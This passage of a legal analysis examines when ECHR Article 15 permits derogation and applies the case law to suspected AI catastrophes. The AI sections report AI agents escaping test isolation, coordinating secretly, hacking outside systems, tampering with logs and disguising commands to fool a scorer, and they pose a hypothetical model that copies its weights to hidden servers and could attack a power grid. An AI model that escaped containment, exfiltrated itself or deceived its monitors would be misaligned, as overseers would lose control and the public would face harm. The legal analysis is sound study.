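Suppose that terrorists kill three thousand people in one city with a single bomb. The next morning, Parliament meets, the courts are open, and the rest of the country goes to work. Lord Hoffmann would presumably have found no emergency unless fear of further attacks began to break down ordinary life. The Strasbourg judges would very probably find one if more attacks seemed likely. They accepted that the terrorist attacks in France between 2015 and 2017 had created an emergency, although the French state kept functioning throughout.

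Article 15 exists to let states protect people from future risks, as the European Court of Human Rights said in *A. and Others*. If the bombers in the example are all dead and nobody is planning another attack, there might be nothing left for emergency measures to prevent, even after three thousand deaths. A past attack matters under Article 15 mainly as evidence of what could happen next, unless its consequences are still dangerous.

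### Two similar phrases

The Siracusa Principles, which do not bind any court, give a fuller definition. A group of international lawyers agreed them in 1984 as a guide to the limits on rights in the ICCPR, whose derogation clause also refers to a threat to the life of the nation.

Under Principle 39, the danger must affect the whole population and all or part of the state's territory. It must also threaten the physical integrity of the population, the state's political independence or territorial integrity, or the existence or basic functioning of the institutions needed to protect the rights in the ICCPR.

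Under this wording, a threat to institutions, which was Lord Hoffmann's concern, would be enough but not required. A threat to people's physical safety would also be enough, provided that it reaches the population as a whole. The bomb in the example would probably qualify if further attacks could happen anywhere in the country. A danger that only one town faced would be harder to include. The wording also fits Northern Ireland better than "the whole population" does on its own, because it expressly allows for an emergency in part of a state's territory.

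The Convention uses a different phrase in Article 4, which prohibits forced labour. Article 4 § 3 (c) makes an exception for work the state demands in "an emergency or calamity threatening the life or well-being of the community". A mayor could rely on this exception to make residents fill sandbags before a flood.

The drafters evidently set a lower standard in Article 4. "Well-being" covers much that falls short of a threat to life, and a "community" can be a village. They left these broader words out of Article 15, which suggests that harm to a nation's well-being does not justify a derogation. A deep recession, for example, could make a whole population poorer without threatening the life of the nation. Principle 41 of the Siracusa Principles expressly excludes economic difficulties as a sufficient reason on their own. The lower standard in Article 4 also makes sense because requiring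 people to fill sandbags for a few days is a much smaller imposition than suspending rights across a country.

### Disease, disaster and other non-violent causes

Every emergency that the Court's guide lists as accepted by the Court involved political violence or the threat of it. The Court appears never to have ruled that a disease, a natural disaster or a technical failure met the threshold. The pandemic could have led to such a ruling, but in *Terheş* the Court did not need to examine Romania's derogation.

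The phrase "other public emergency" in Article 15 is open-ended enough to include non-violent emergencies, and a calamity that is grave enough is surely an emergency. The phrase in the equally authentic French text, "danger public" (public danger), does not suggest that violence is required either. Article 4 § 3 (c) mentions calamities and Article 15 does not, but this is not convincing evidence that the drafters meant to exclude them from Article 15.

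The evidence on the other side is better, although none of it is a ruling. The *Lawless* definition depends on the effects of a crisis and does not mention its cause. In the Greek case, the former Commission's investigators described an exceptional danger as one that ordinary restrictions for public safety, health and order cannot contain. The mention of health suggests that a disease could qualify.

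The same investigators also found that the Greek strikes had caused no serious disorganisation of "vital supplies, utilities or services", let alone one involving the whole nation. The European Commission of Human Rights did not have to decide whether a large enough disruption would have counted as a threat to the life of the nation, but there would have been little reason to check for one if only violence mattered.

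The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, said in its General Comment No. 29 (2001) that a state might seek to derogate in a natural catastrophe or major industrial accident, and that it would still have to show a threat to the life of the nation. The Committee's views do not bind the Strasbourg judges, but Article 15 and the ICCPR's derogation clause have a common origin and use nearly the same words. The ten states that derogated over Covid-19 evidently believed that a disease could qualify. Their practice gives that reading some support, though none of them obtained a ruling confirming it.

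The Court would therefore probably accept a non-violent emergency if the effects were serious enough. A flood that destroyed one valley would not normally qualify, because the rest of the nation could carry on and help. A power failure that lasted for weeks across a whole country would be much more likely to qualify, because water, payments, hospitals and courts could all stop working, even if few people died at first. Lord Hoffmann's reading might suit this case better than it suits terrorism, since a country without electricity could lose the ability to function as a civil community even if nobody attacked it.

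## Imminence, evidence and deference to governments

Most of the emergencies the Court has accepted were already under way when the government derogated. Turkish soldiers had tried to seize power, and violence had been killing people in Northern Ireland for years. A state that derogates to prevent a disaster has no damage to point to, so it has to persuade judges with a forecast, as the British government did in *A. and Others*.

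### An attack that had not happened

Al-Qaeda had not attacked the United Kingdom when the government derogated in 2001. The detainees told the European Court of Human Rights that there was no precedent for treating "an inchoate fear of a terrorist attack" as an emergency. They argued that the earlier cases all concerned terrorism already under way.

Ministers' own statements supported the case of the detainees who challenged the United Kingdom's derogation. On 15 October 2001, less than four weeks before he made the derogation order, the Home Secretary told MPs that he had "no immediate intelligence" of a specific threat to the country. The government said much the same in March 2002.

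The Attorney General, who represented the Home Secretary in the House of Lords, answered that imminence did not depend on a date. According to the text of the Belmarsh judgment published by the UK Parliament, he argued that an atrocity was imminent if a body such as al-Qaeda credibly threatened it, had shown that it was able and willing to carry it out, and might do so without warning at any time. He said that a government responsible for people's safety did not have to wait for disaster to strike.

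The Grand Chamber accepted this argument in very similar words. It did not criticise the British authorities for fearing an imminent attack, "in that an atrocity might be committed without warning at any time". It also refused to read the requirement of imminence so narrowly that a state had to "wait for disaster to strike".

A danger can be imminent even if the government does not know when or where the harm will happen. Suppose that engineers find a deep crack in a dam above a capital city and tell ministers that it could fail tonight or hold for ten years. On the reasoning in *A. and Others*, the danger is probably imminent, because there may be no warning. The case would be different if the dam were sound and the engineers expected it to become unsafe in ten years, because it could not fail "at any time" and the government would have time to repair it.

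The phrase does not indicate how likely a disaster is, however. A large meteorite could also hit the capital without warning tonight, but no court would accept a derogation on that basis. The evidence must show that the danger is credible, though the Court has never said how probable a disaster must be.

In the British case, the best evidence that the threat was credible came from abroad. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people in the United States, a close ally of Britain, two months before the derogation order. The harm was new to Britain but had a close and recent precedent elsewhere, so *A. and Others* is weaker authority for a government that fears something with no precedent anywhere.

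Lord Hope reached the same result by different reasoning. He thought that the threat of attacks was itself a current emergency, although the attacks were not yet imminent. He recognised that attacks were likely to come without warning, so it might never be possible to say when they had become imminent. The distinction between the threat and an attack mattered to him because, if the threat is the emergency, a government has to justify its measures by the situation it faces now, not by the much worse one that would follow an attack.

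His account seems more accurate than the Grand Chamber's. A government with no specific intelligence can truthfully say that it is in danger. "Imminent" is a strained description of the London bombings of July 2005, which came more than three and a half years later. But the Grand Chamber's account binds the United Kingdom, and other governments will rely on it.

### Facts known at the time

The European Court of Human Rights judges a threat mainly on the facts known when the state derogated. Governments have to decide whether to derogate before they know what will happen. If judges relied on hindsight, a government that had prevented an attack might seem never to have faced a threat.

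Judges may still take later information into account. The Court borrowed this rule from *Vilvarajah and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1991), a case about asylum seekers Britain had sent back to Sri Lanka. In *A. and Others* it cited the 2005 bombings and attempted bombings in London as proof that the danger had been "very real", even though the government had withdrawn its derogation that March.

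In practice this probably favours governments, because a later attack helps to confirm the forecast but the absence of one does little to refute it. As Lord Bingham said in the Belmarsh judgment, a prediction is not shown to be unreasonable just because the predicted event does not occur.

Later information can more easily undermine a government's claims about existing facts than its predictions. Armenia said that the protesters in Yerevan had firearms, but more than a decade later it could not prove this. Judges can check whether a group had weapons much more easily than they can check whether it would have used them.

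The case is harder when a government derogates because of an honest mistake. For example, an intelligence service might tell ministers that a group has made a nerve agent, and the government might derogate before learning that an informant invented the report. The emphasis on what was known at the time should help ministers who had good reason to believe the report. But a false report is not a known fact, and a court might well ask what they did to check it. The Grand Chamber did not have to settle this in *A. and Others*, where all the national judges accepted that the danger was credible, and Lord Hoffmann did so despite what he called "the fiasco over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction".

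A government that acts on a forecast therefore has good reason to write down its evidence before it acts. The British government wrote down some of its evidence afterwards, but Lord Hope accepted that the material justified the view it had taken in November 2001. He relied on two public summaries of the evidence and two witness statements from Robert Whalley, a senior Home Office official, who signed them in March and June 2002, several months after the derogation.

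### Calls for a stricter standard

Principle 54 of the Siracusa Principles seems to count directly against derogating on the basis of a forecast. It requires each emergency measure to address "an actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and rules out measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The Home Secretary's statement of October 2001 sounds quite close to such an apprehension.

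Principle 54 does not carry much legal weight at the European Court of Human Rights. It comes from a non-binding guide to a different treaty, the ICCPR. It is also about strict necessity, so it applies to each measure and not to the existence of an emergency. The threshold for an emergency is in Principle 39, which accepts "actual or imminent danger", much as the Court does. The Court quoted Principle 54 among the background materials in *A. and Others*, but did not mention it when deciding whether there was an emergency.

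It may also be possible to reconcile the two, because Principle 54 rules out measures based "merely" on apprehension. A fear based on a group's recent attacks and its known links to the country is more than an apprehension, even if nobody knows what the group will do next. A government that argued only that such a group might one day exist would find it much harder to satisfy the principle.

Alvaro Gil-Robles, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed the British derogation in an opinion of August 2002. He did not think "general appeals to an increased risk of terrorist activity" after 11 September were enough to justify it. Several European states had long suffered from terrorism without derogating, and none had found it necessary to derogate in the current circumstances either. Britain would therefore have to produce "detailed information pointing to a real and imminent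 danger to public safety".

The Commissioner's opinion did not bind the Court, because he advises states and does not decide cases. The Grand Chamber quoted it and accepted that there was an emergency, without saying whether the government had met his standard. The government probably had not met it if "detailed" meant knowledge of a particular plot. But the word could also mean information about al-Qaeda's methods, its supporters in Britain and its preparations, and Lord Hope thought there was ample public evidence of those.

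In January 2002, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, resolved that states should not derogate at all in the fight against terrorism. This was a political recommendation, and the Court did not follow it.

None of these texts would stop a government from derogating over something that has not happened yet, but they could influence a judge who doubted the evidence. Lord Bingham cited the Commissioner's observations as one reason he found the question of the emergency "important and difficult".

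### The margin of appreciation

The margin of appreciation allowed the Grand Chamber to accept the British forecast without examining it closely. The classic explanation is in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), which the European Court of Human Rights still quotes in its guide. Each state is responsible for the life of its own nation, so the state must first decide whether an emergency threatens that life and how far to go in response. National authorities are also better placed than international judges to decide both questions because they are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment".

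The argument that governments are in closer contact with events is strongest during a crisis, because ministers have intelligence services and may have only hours to decide. But by the time a case reaches Strasbourg, the judges may know more than ministers did. The argument about governments' responsibility does not weaken in the same way, because somebody has to decide how much risk a country should accept, and a government that misjudges this has to answer to the people who live there.

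The emergency in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* was undisputed, but later judges have applied the same approach when the parties disagreed about whether there was one.

The margin governs the relationship between the Court and a state, and does not determine how much freedom a country's own judges should give their government. The British government argued in Strasbourg that the House of Lords should have allowed ministers and Parliament a much wider margin over the detentions. The Grand Chamber replied that the margin was "a tool to define relations between the domestic authorities and the Court", and that it could not work in the same way between the organs of one state. National courts are part of the "national authorities" to which Strasbourg defers.

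Lord Hoffmann had already reached the same conclusion in the Belmarsh judgment. He reasoned that if the Strasbourg judges leave it largely to the state to decide whether an emergency exists, then "we, as a United Kingdom court, have to decide the matter for ourselves".

A national court may still defer to ministers for reasons rooted in its own constitution, but it may also be stricter than Strasbourg. In *A. and Others* the Grand Chamber said that it would depart from the Lords' conclusions only if the Lords had misread Article 15 or the case law, or had been manifestly unreasonable. It would presumably show similar respect to a national court that found there was no emergency, so a government may well find a forecast harder to defend in its own courts than in Strasbourg.

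### Who saw the secret evidence

The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) was the only British court or tribunal that read the closed material in the derogation case. The detainees and their own lawyers could not see this material, so security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued on the detainees' behalf. Once a special advocate had seen closed material in SIAC's proceedings, he could not speak to the detainee or his lawyers without permission. Nine of the thirteen serving special advocates later told a parliamentary committee that this restriction made it seriously difficult to represent anyone.

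In July 2002 SIAC ruled that the public evidence was enough to establish an emergency and that the closed material confirmed it. On appeal, nobody asked the Court of Appeal to read the closed material, and the Attorney General expressly declined to ask the House of Lords to do so. Lord Bingham, who had not seen the closed material, inferred that it strengthened the public evidence without changing its essential character. That inference seems fair, since a government with decisive secret evidence would normally want the judges to see it.

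In his judgment, which the UK Parliament published, Lord Bingham gave three reasons for not disturbing SIAC's finding. The first was that SIAC's decisions could be appealed only on points of law, and SIAC had made no legal mistake in reaching a conclusion that the public evidence could support. This reason would not help a government in a country where the higher courts can reconsider the facts.

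The second was *Lawless*. Lord Bingham called the IRA's activity in that case "very low-level" and clearly doubted the decision. But if Ireland could find an emergency on those facts, he thought, Britain could hardly be faulted for finding one in the much more dangerous situation after 11 September. He weakened this reasoning by also suggesting that the breadth of the margin of appreciation might explain *Lawless*. If so, the decision shows what an international court will tolerate and is a poor guide to what a national court should accept when it has to decide the matter for itself.

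Lord Bingham's third reason has the widest application. Whether there was an emergency depended on what people around the world might do, when they might do it and what would follow. Human behaviour is harder to predict than the tides, and he thought a responsible government would err on the side of caution. He saw this as a largely political judgment, so he gave great weight to the views of ministers and Parliament. He thought the courts should have a larger role the more legal a question was, and he did not show the same deference when he considered the detentions.

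He reached his conclusion "not without misgiving" and said that Lord Hoffmann's dissent had strengthened his doubts. Lord Scott also hesitated, so at least three of the nine Law Lords, including Lord Hoffmann, had serious doubts or disagreed outright.

Lord Hope did not share their hesitation about the evidence. He thought that judging an emergency, whether caused by terrorism or a natural disaster, lay outside the expertise of the courts, including SIAC. But he warned that imminent emergencies arouse fear, and that the courts should watch a government's judgment very carefully when it uses that judgment to justify emergency powers.

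### Does the Court look hard enough?

The Grand Chamber deferred to an apparently broad consensus among the British government, Parliament and courts, but most of these institutions had relied on others. The higher courts had relied on SIAC. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in November 2001 that the Home Secretary had shown it no evidence of an emergency, and in February 2004 it still said that Parliament had not received enough. The Grand Chamber seems to have had only the open material.

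Wallace (2020) argues in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* that this is typical. He accuses the Court of "extreme deference" to states and says it has given only limited scrutiny to the threats they cite. He thinks the Court risks "dereliction of duty" in trying to respect subsidiarity, the principle that states have the first responsibility for protecting Convention rights.

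He also argues that derogations need close supervision because serious abuses have accompanied them. Britain derogated for several of its colonies during uprisings, and its forces used some or all of five brutal interrogation techniques in places including Malaya, Kenya, Cyprus and Aden. This history is a good reason for judges to be careful about a government's account of an emergency, although it does not prove that the derogations caused the abuse, since an armed uprising could lead to both.

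The Court's own guide supports part of Wallace's criticism. It acknowledges that the Strasbourg institutions have generally deferred to national authorities on whether an emergency exists, and gives only two examples of a government failing to show that one existed, Greece in 1969 and Armenia in 2021. Wallace wrote before the Armenian judgment, which shows that the Court is prepared to reject a weak claim. But that case was mostly about what had happened on one day and night in Yerevan. The former Commission's investigation of the Greek colonels remains the better example of a Strasbourg institution testing a forecast and finding it unconvincing.

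The reply to Wallace is that subsidiarity is part of how the Convention is meant to work. Protocol No. 15 has since added the principle to its preamble. In *A. and Others*, SIAC had read the secret evidence and, according to the government, heard witnesses under cross-examination. If the Grand Chamber had made its own assessment seven years later, it would have replaced SIAC's decision with one based on less evidence.

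This answer is good where an independent national body has tested the threat, but much less convincing where none has. Gil-Robles wrote in his 2002 opinion that states enjoy a large margin because the Convention presupposes scrutiny by parliament beforehand and by judges afterwards. As Wallace points out, emergency powers tend to strengthen the executive at the expense of both. The Court would then be deferring to checks that the emergency had weakened.

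The Court would be sensible to defer less when national checks have been poor. *A. and Others* is consistent with that approach, since the judges gave most weight to the national courts. *Lawless* is harder to reconcile with it, because the Court accepted Ireland's emergency although no Irish court had considered the Convention question. So there is no firm rule that a government must put its forecast before an independent tribunal, but doing so will put it in a much better position in Strasbourg.

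### Uncertain science and the duty to protect life

The British courts faced uncertainty about what people would do. Uncertainty can also be scientific, when researchers have not established how much harm something causes. The Court has said more about scientific uncertainty under Article 2, the right to life, which can require a state to protect people from a danger as well as forbidding it to kill them.

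In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), residents of Campania, the region around Naples, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about decades of illegal dumping, burying and burning of waste, often by organised criminal groups. The area is known as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or Land of Fires (Heri, *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, 2025). On 30 January 2025 a chamber of the Court found that Italy had breached the right to life by failing to deal with the problem (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025).

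Italy had a duty to protect the residents because the pollution created what the registry's summary calls a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent risk". The judges held that scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on a particular applicant's health did not remove that duty. The applicants also did not have to prove that pollution had directly caused a specific illness or death. A commentary on Strasbourg Observers describes this as an application of the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to act against a serious danger.

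A government could fairly cite this judgment to defend acting early. If a state can breach Article 2 by waiting for certainty, the Court can hardly require certainty before the state acts. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, took a similar view in its July 2002 guidelines on terrorism. It said that the duty to protect life fully justifies the fight against terrorism, provided that the measures are not arbitrary or discriminatory and are supervised.

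The uncertainty in *Cannavacciuolo* was fairly narrow, though. Campania was known to contain toxic waste, and the uncertainty was about what it had done to each person. Even so, the Court turned away applicants who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in the affected areas. The case gives much less help to a government that is unsure whether the source of danger exists at all, as could happen with evidence about an AI system.

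A duty to act does not prove that there is an emergency under Article 15. The Article 2 duty concerns risks to people's lives, whereas Article 15 requires a threat to the life of the nation. Lord Hoffmann observed that protecting lives and property is a duty that a government "owes all the time" and must perform without destroying constitutional freedoms. The Grand Chamber rejected his narrow reading of Article 15, but one can accept this point without accepting that reading.

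A state can also usually perform the duty under ordinary law. The Court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform, all within two years of the judgment becoming final. None of this obviously requires a derogation, and an emergency exists under Article 15 only if ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate. The word "imminent" also had a different meaning. Decades-old pollution could be imminent because people were still being exposed to it, which does not mean that a national crisis was about to begin.

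Scientific doubt also affects different people in the two situations. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it did not excuse a state that had done too little to protect people at risk. A government that relies on Article 15 is trying to justify restricting somebody's rights. If doubt about the danger counted in its favour, the people whose rights were restricted would bear the consequences of what the government did not know.

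Suppose tests find a chemical in a city's water supply, and scientists disagree about whether it causes cancer. The state may well have to close the wells and bring in clean water before the scientists agree, and it can do so without derogating. If the contamination left most of the country without drinking water, there could be a public emergency, because hospitals, schools and workplaces could no longer function. The state's duty to protect the people who drank the water would not be what made it an emergency.

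## Whether a suspected AI catastrophe would qualify

No court appears to have decided whether an AI system can threaten the life of a nation, and legal scholars do not seem to have addressed the question either. The closest academic work covers related subjects. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) examines the obligations in a recent, separate Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, 2025) presents the findings of an International Law Association committee on states' use of emergency measures, mostly over the last three decades. The committee found that states had taken such measures in "increasingly numerous and diverse contexts", sometimes without declaring an emergency or notifying anyone.

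Some of the debate about Article 15 would also apply to AI. Greene urged states to derogate over Covid-19 and would presumably advise the same for a nationwide AI shutdown. Wallace, who accuses the Court of extreme deference, would presumably want the judges to examine the technical evidence closely.

Whether a suspected AI catastrophe would qualify has to be judged by analogy with existing cases, and depends heavily on the facts. If a spreading AI system disrupted hospitals and payments across a country, the Court would very probably accept that there was an emergency. It would probably also accept this if there was good evidence that a system had copied itself to unknown servers and could attack the power grid. A break-in at one company that ended within days would not be enough, and an expert forecast of a serious chance of catastrophe within years probably would not be either.

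### A break-in at one company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, it found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

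The agents used exposed passwords to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an article in an online newsletter. OpenAI did not detect this until 19 July.

If the same thing happened to a company in a Convention state and the government derogated, the derogation would fail almost every element of the threshold test. Developers would have lost some security and perhaps some data, but the rest of the population would hardly have noticed. Ten people died in Yerevan in 2008, and the Court still found no threat to the life of the nation. The government could also use ordinary criminal law or order the developer to stop the tests, both of which the Convention permits in normal times. The attack would also have ended six days before anyone knew about it.

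The Hugging Face attack would be more useful to a government as evidence in a later case. It shows that agents can escape from isolation, work together and attack an outside company without their developer noticing for days. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents also reached American government sites. They accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). After two such disclosures, a government could reasonably argue that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off.

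A European government could cite these incidents even though they involved American organisations. In 2003 SIAC, the British tribunal that had upheld the emergency, held that attacks on an ally could put the United Kingdom at risk. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *A. and Others*, SIAC reasoned that a nation's life includes its diplomatic, cultural and tourism-related activities abroad.

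The answer would change if the agents had altered the files that other organisations download from the platform. If hospitals and banks had installed those files, a break-in at one company could quickly become a national problem. The answer would also change if investigators found that the agents still had access to other systems, because emergency measures would then address a continuing danger.

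### Hospitals and payments across a country

In the easiest of the four cases for a government, an AI system is spreading from network to network. Hospitals across the country have lost their patient records, card payments are failing, and engineers cannot say when either will recover. The harm is already happening, affects the whole population, and interferes with things that people can only do together. The investigators in the Greek case looked for disruption of "vital supplies, utilities or services" on a national scale and did not find it. Here a government could show such disruption from hospital and bank records.

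The government would not have to prove at this stage that an AI system was responsible. The *Lawless* definition concerns the effects of a crisis, so the same failures would count if a faulty software update had caused them. The cause would matter a great deal, however, to whether a halt order was necessary, because switching off a model would not end a disruption it had not caused.

A company's best argument against the derogation would be that ordinary restrictions were adequate. The government could have ordered the system offline under the property article, so the situation was not exceptional in the sense of the Greek case. This argument is fair but would probably fail. In *A. and Others* the Grand Chamber recited the requirement that ordinary restrictions be plainly inadequate, then found an emergency without examining that requirement separately. It is hard to imagine the judges being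 stricter when hospitals throughout a country had stopped working normally.

How long the disruption lasted, or seemed likely to last, would matter more. A failure in the United States, which is not bound by the Convention, is a useful comparison. On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, a flood of data disrupted the network that carries aircraft communications and radar feeds. The disruption affected 17 of the country's 22 main air traffic control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the failure. Life-saving, law enforcement and military flights continued, and normal traffic resumed that evening.

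CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reported that the stoppage lasted about five hours. The same failure in a European country would be a national disruption, but it would probably not threaten the life of the nation, because it would affect only one kind of transport for one evening.

The failure also shows how easily a government could blame the wrong cause. The transport secretary said there was no sign of a cyberattack on the air traffic network. Officials ruled out a new AI system and blamed ageing equipment (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). But Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase had outages at around the same time, and many people, including the Director of National Intelligence, thought the outages too strange to be a coincidence (Mother Jones, *It feels like everything is breaking,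 and it's not even hackers*, 2026). Rob Karas, an official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they were up only "a little bit" (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*, 2026).

If a government had derogated that weekend on the ground that AI was attacking the country, it would have been wrong about the cause and would have exaggerated the scale. The Court's emphasis on facts known at the time would not have helped the government much, because a hunch that several outages must be connected is not a known fact. A count like Karas's would have been a simple way to check part of that hunch.

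Only one of the recent outages had a publicly confirmed link to AI, and it was not an attack. Mother Jones reported that the National Security Agency's internal communications failed while the agency was fixing a security flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI was revealing so many flaws that organisations had to repair too much at once. If he is right, AI could contribute to serious disruption without any system being out of control. A government might then have an emergency but little reason to halt a model, since halting it would not remove the flaws.

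The United Kingdom faced a closer case in the same month, when a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The government ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), and neither required a derogation.

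An attack that took one ministry's services offline for a few days would not meet the threshold. If the attack stopped pensions and benefits for weeks, so that millions of people could not buy food, it might well qualify. Conversely, the Court might not regard disruption to hospitals and payments as a threat to organised life if hospitals could use paper records and shops could take cash until the systems recovered the next day.

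### Copies on unknown servers

The scenario closest to *A. and Others* is one where a government has evidence of a serious danger but nobody has been harmed. Suppose investigators find logs showing that a model copied its weights to rented servers in several countries, but they cannot find the servers. In earlier tests, the same model had broken into a replica of the control system for the national power grid.

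A long power failure across a country would threaten its organised life, so this type of harm is serious enough. The danger is also imminent in the sense the Grand Chamber accepted, because an attack could come without warning at any time. Ordinary restrictions look more clearly inadequate here than in the other cases, because the copies would keep running even if the developer obeyed an order to switch off its model.

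The difficulty is showing that an attack is credible. In 2001 the British government had good evidence about al-Qaeda's intentions. According to the derogation notice and the European Court of Human Rights' account of the facts, al-Qaeda had claimed responsibility for attacks that killed several thousand people, many of them British. Lord Hope found that a significant number of foreign nationals in the country had "the will and the capability" to mount equally destructive attacks. Intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan in the previous five years.

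A government would have nothing like this for an AI system, which has no manifesto and has not claimed responsibility for killing anyone. The Hugging Face agents did have a record of attacking computers, but apparently to get a good result in a test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had tampered with logs and disguised the commands they were running. Disguised commands appeared in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, and the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than people, according to AND Magazine. This is much stronger evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task than that they would cut off a country's electricity.

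Hostile intention is not a legal requirement, however. Neither *Lawless* nor the Greek case mentions it, and a danger such as a cracked dam involves no intention. Al-Qaeda's aims mattered because they helped to show that it would probably use its abilities. For an AI system, the evidence of this would have to come from its behaviour. Judges would want to know what task the model was pursuing when it copied itself, whether it had tried to enter the grid's computers, and whether it had evaded attempts to shut it down.

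The ability to attack the grid cannot by itself create an emergency. Some foreign governments probably have that ability already, and if it were enough, much of Europe would be in a permanent emergency. A government could correctly reply that foreign states have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation, and that nobody can count on a copied AI system to have any. But that argument rests on what is not known about the system, and it would be much more persuasive with some evidence of what the system was doing.

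The government would have a stronger case in one respect than Britain had in 2001, when the Home Secretary could point to no specific threat. Server logs and test results would provide specific evidence, closer to the "detailed information" that the Commissioner for Human Rights wanted from the British government in 2002. But the evidence of motive would be weak, whereas Britain had strong evidence of al-Qaeda's motives.

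The Court would probably accept that the emergency qualified if the logs were genuine, the copies could run and an independent national court had examined the evidence. Examination by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, would help but would not be equivalent to review by a court. AISI is part of a government department and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, whereas SIAC was a tribunal that heard arguments against the government.

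A suspected AI catastrophe would probably not qualify if engineers established that none of the servers holding copies of the model had the hardware to run it. The copies would then be little more than stored files until somebody moved them. But if the system had already entered a substation's computers, it would be very hard to argue that the danger was not credible.

To derogate, a government would need evidence that something like this has happened, not just a prediction that it will. International Business Times UK reported that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, and that some could involve self-replicating AI worms or agents operating in the wild. He may be right, but expecting to discover a copied system in 2027 would not allow a government to derogate in 2026.

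### A serious chance of catastrophe within years

Governments can already cite official warnings about where AI development is heading. In November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. One reason was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as writing that AI that improves itself without human involvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

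The institute also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models since then have improved even faster.

Other officials have been at least as worried. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major cyberattack "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's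 AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

These warnings are poor evidence of an emergency under Article 15, though a court could not dismiss them as science fiction. The AISI directors said that they remained "highly uncertain", and Homeland Security Newswire notes that researchers' longer-term predictions of losing control of AI are contested. The doubling times measure how well models perform on tests, not how likely a catastrophe is or when it might happen.

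Imminence is the most obvious problem, because a model that does not yet exist cannot cause immediate harm. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, was already able to attack on any day in 2001.

There is also time to legislate, so the lack of a power to halt AI systems is a poor reason to derogate. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for a regulator with powers to pause high-risk training and suspend unsafe services, and it listed the lack of such powers among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This gap does not show that ordinary measures are inadequate. The test in the Greek case was whether the restrictions that the *Convention* permits were inadequate, and a parliament that has not yet legislated has not tried them. Parliament can legislate quickly, and it passed the 2001 terrorism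 Act in two weeks.

The British government's conduct would make a derogation hard to defend on this evidence. Burnham said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He then announced a Cabinet committee and more money for testing and defence. He also hoped to reach an international agreement at a summit in November 2027, although he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. In September the government had rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

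An AI company would quote all of this in court. It might not be decisive, since the Home Secretary's reassurances in October 2001 did not defeat the British derogation. But he was talking about the lack of a specific plot, and al-Qaeda already existed.

A higher estimate of the risk would not necessarily change the answer. Even if most experts thought a catastrophe was more likely than not in 2031, a parliament would still have several years to ban the training they feared. Evidence about a particular training run would matter more. If a company expected to finish training a model within weeks, smaller versions had repeatedly escaped from isolation, and the company had no working way to contain the larger one, the danger would have an identifiable source and could arise very soon. A derogation would then be much easier to defend.

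### Harm that nobody can undo

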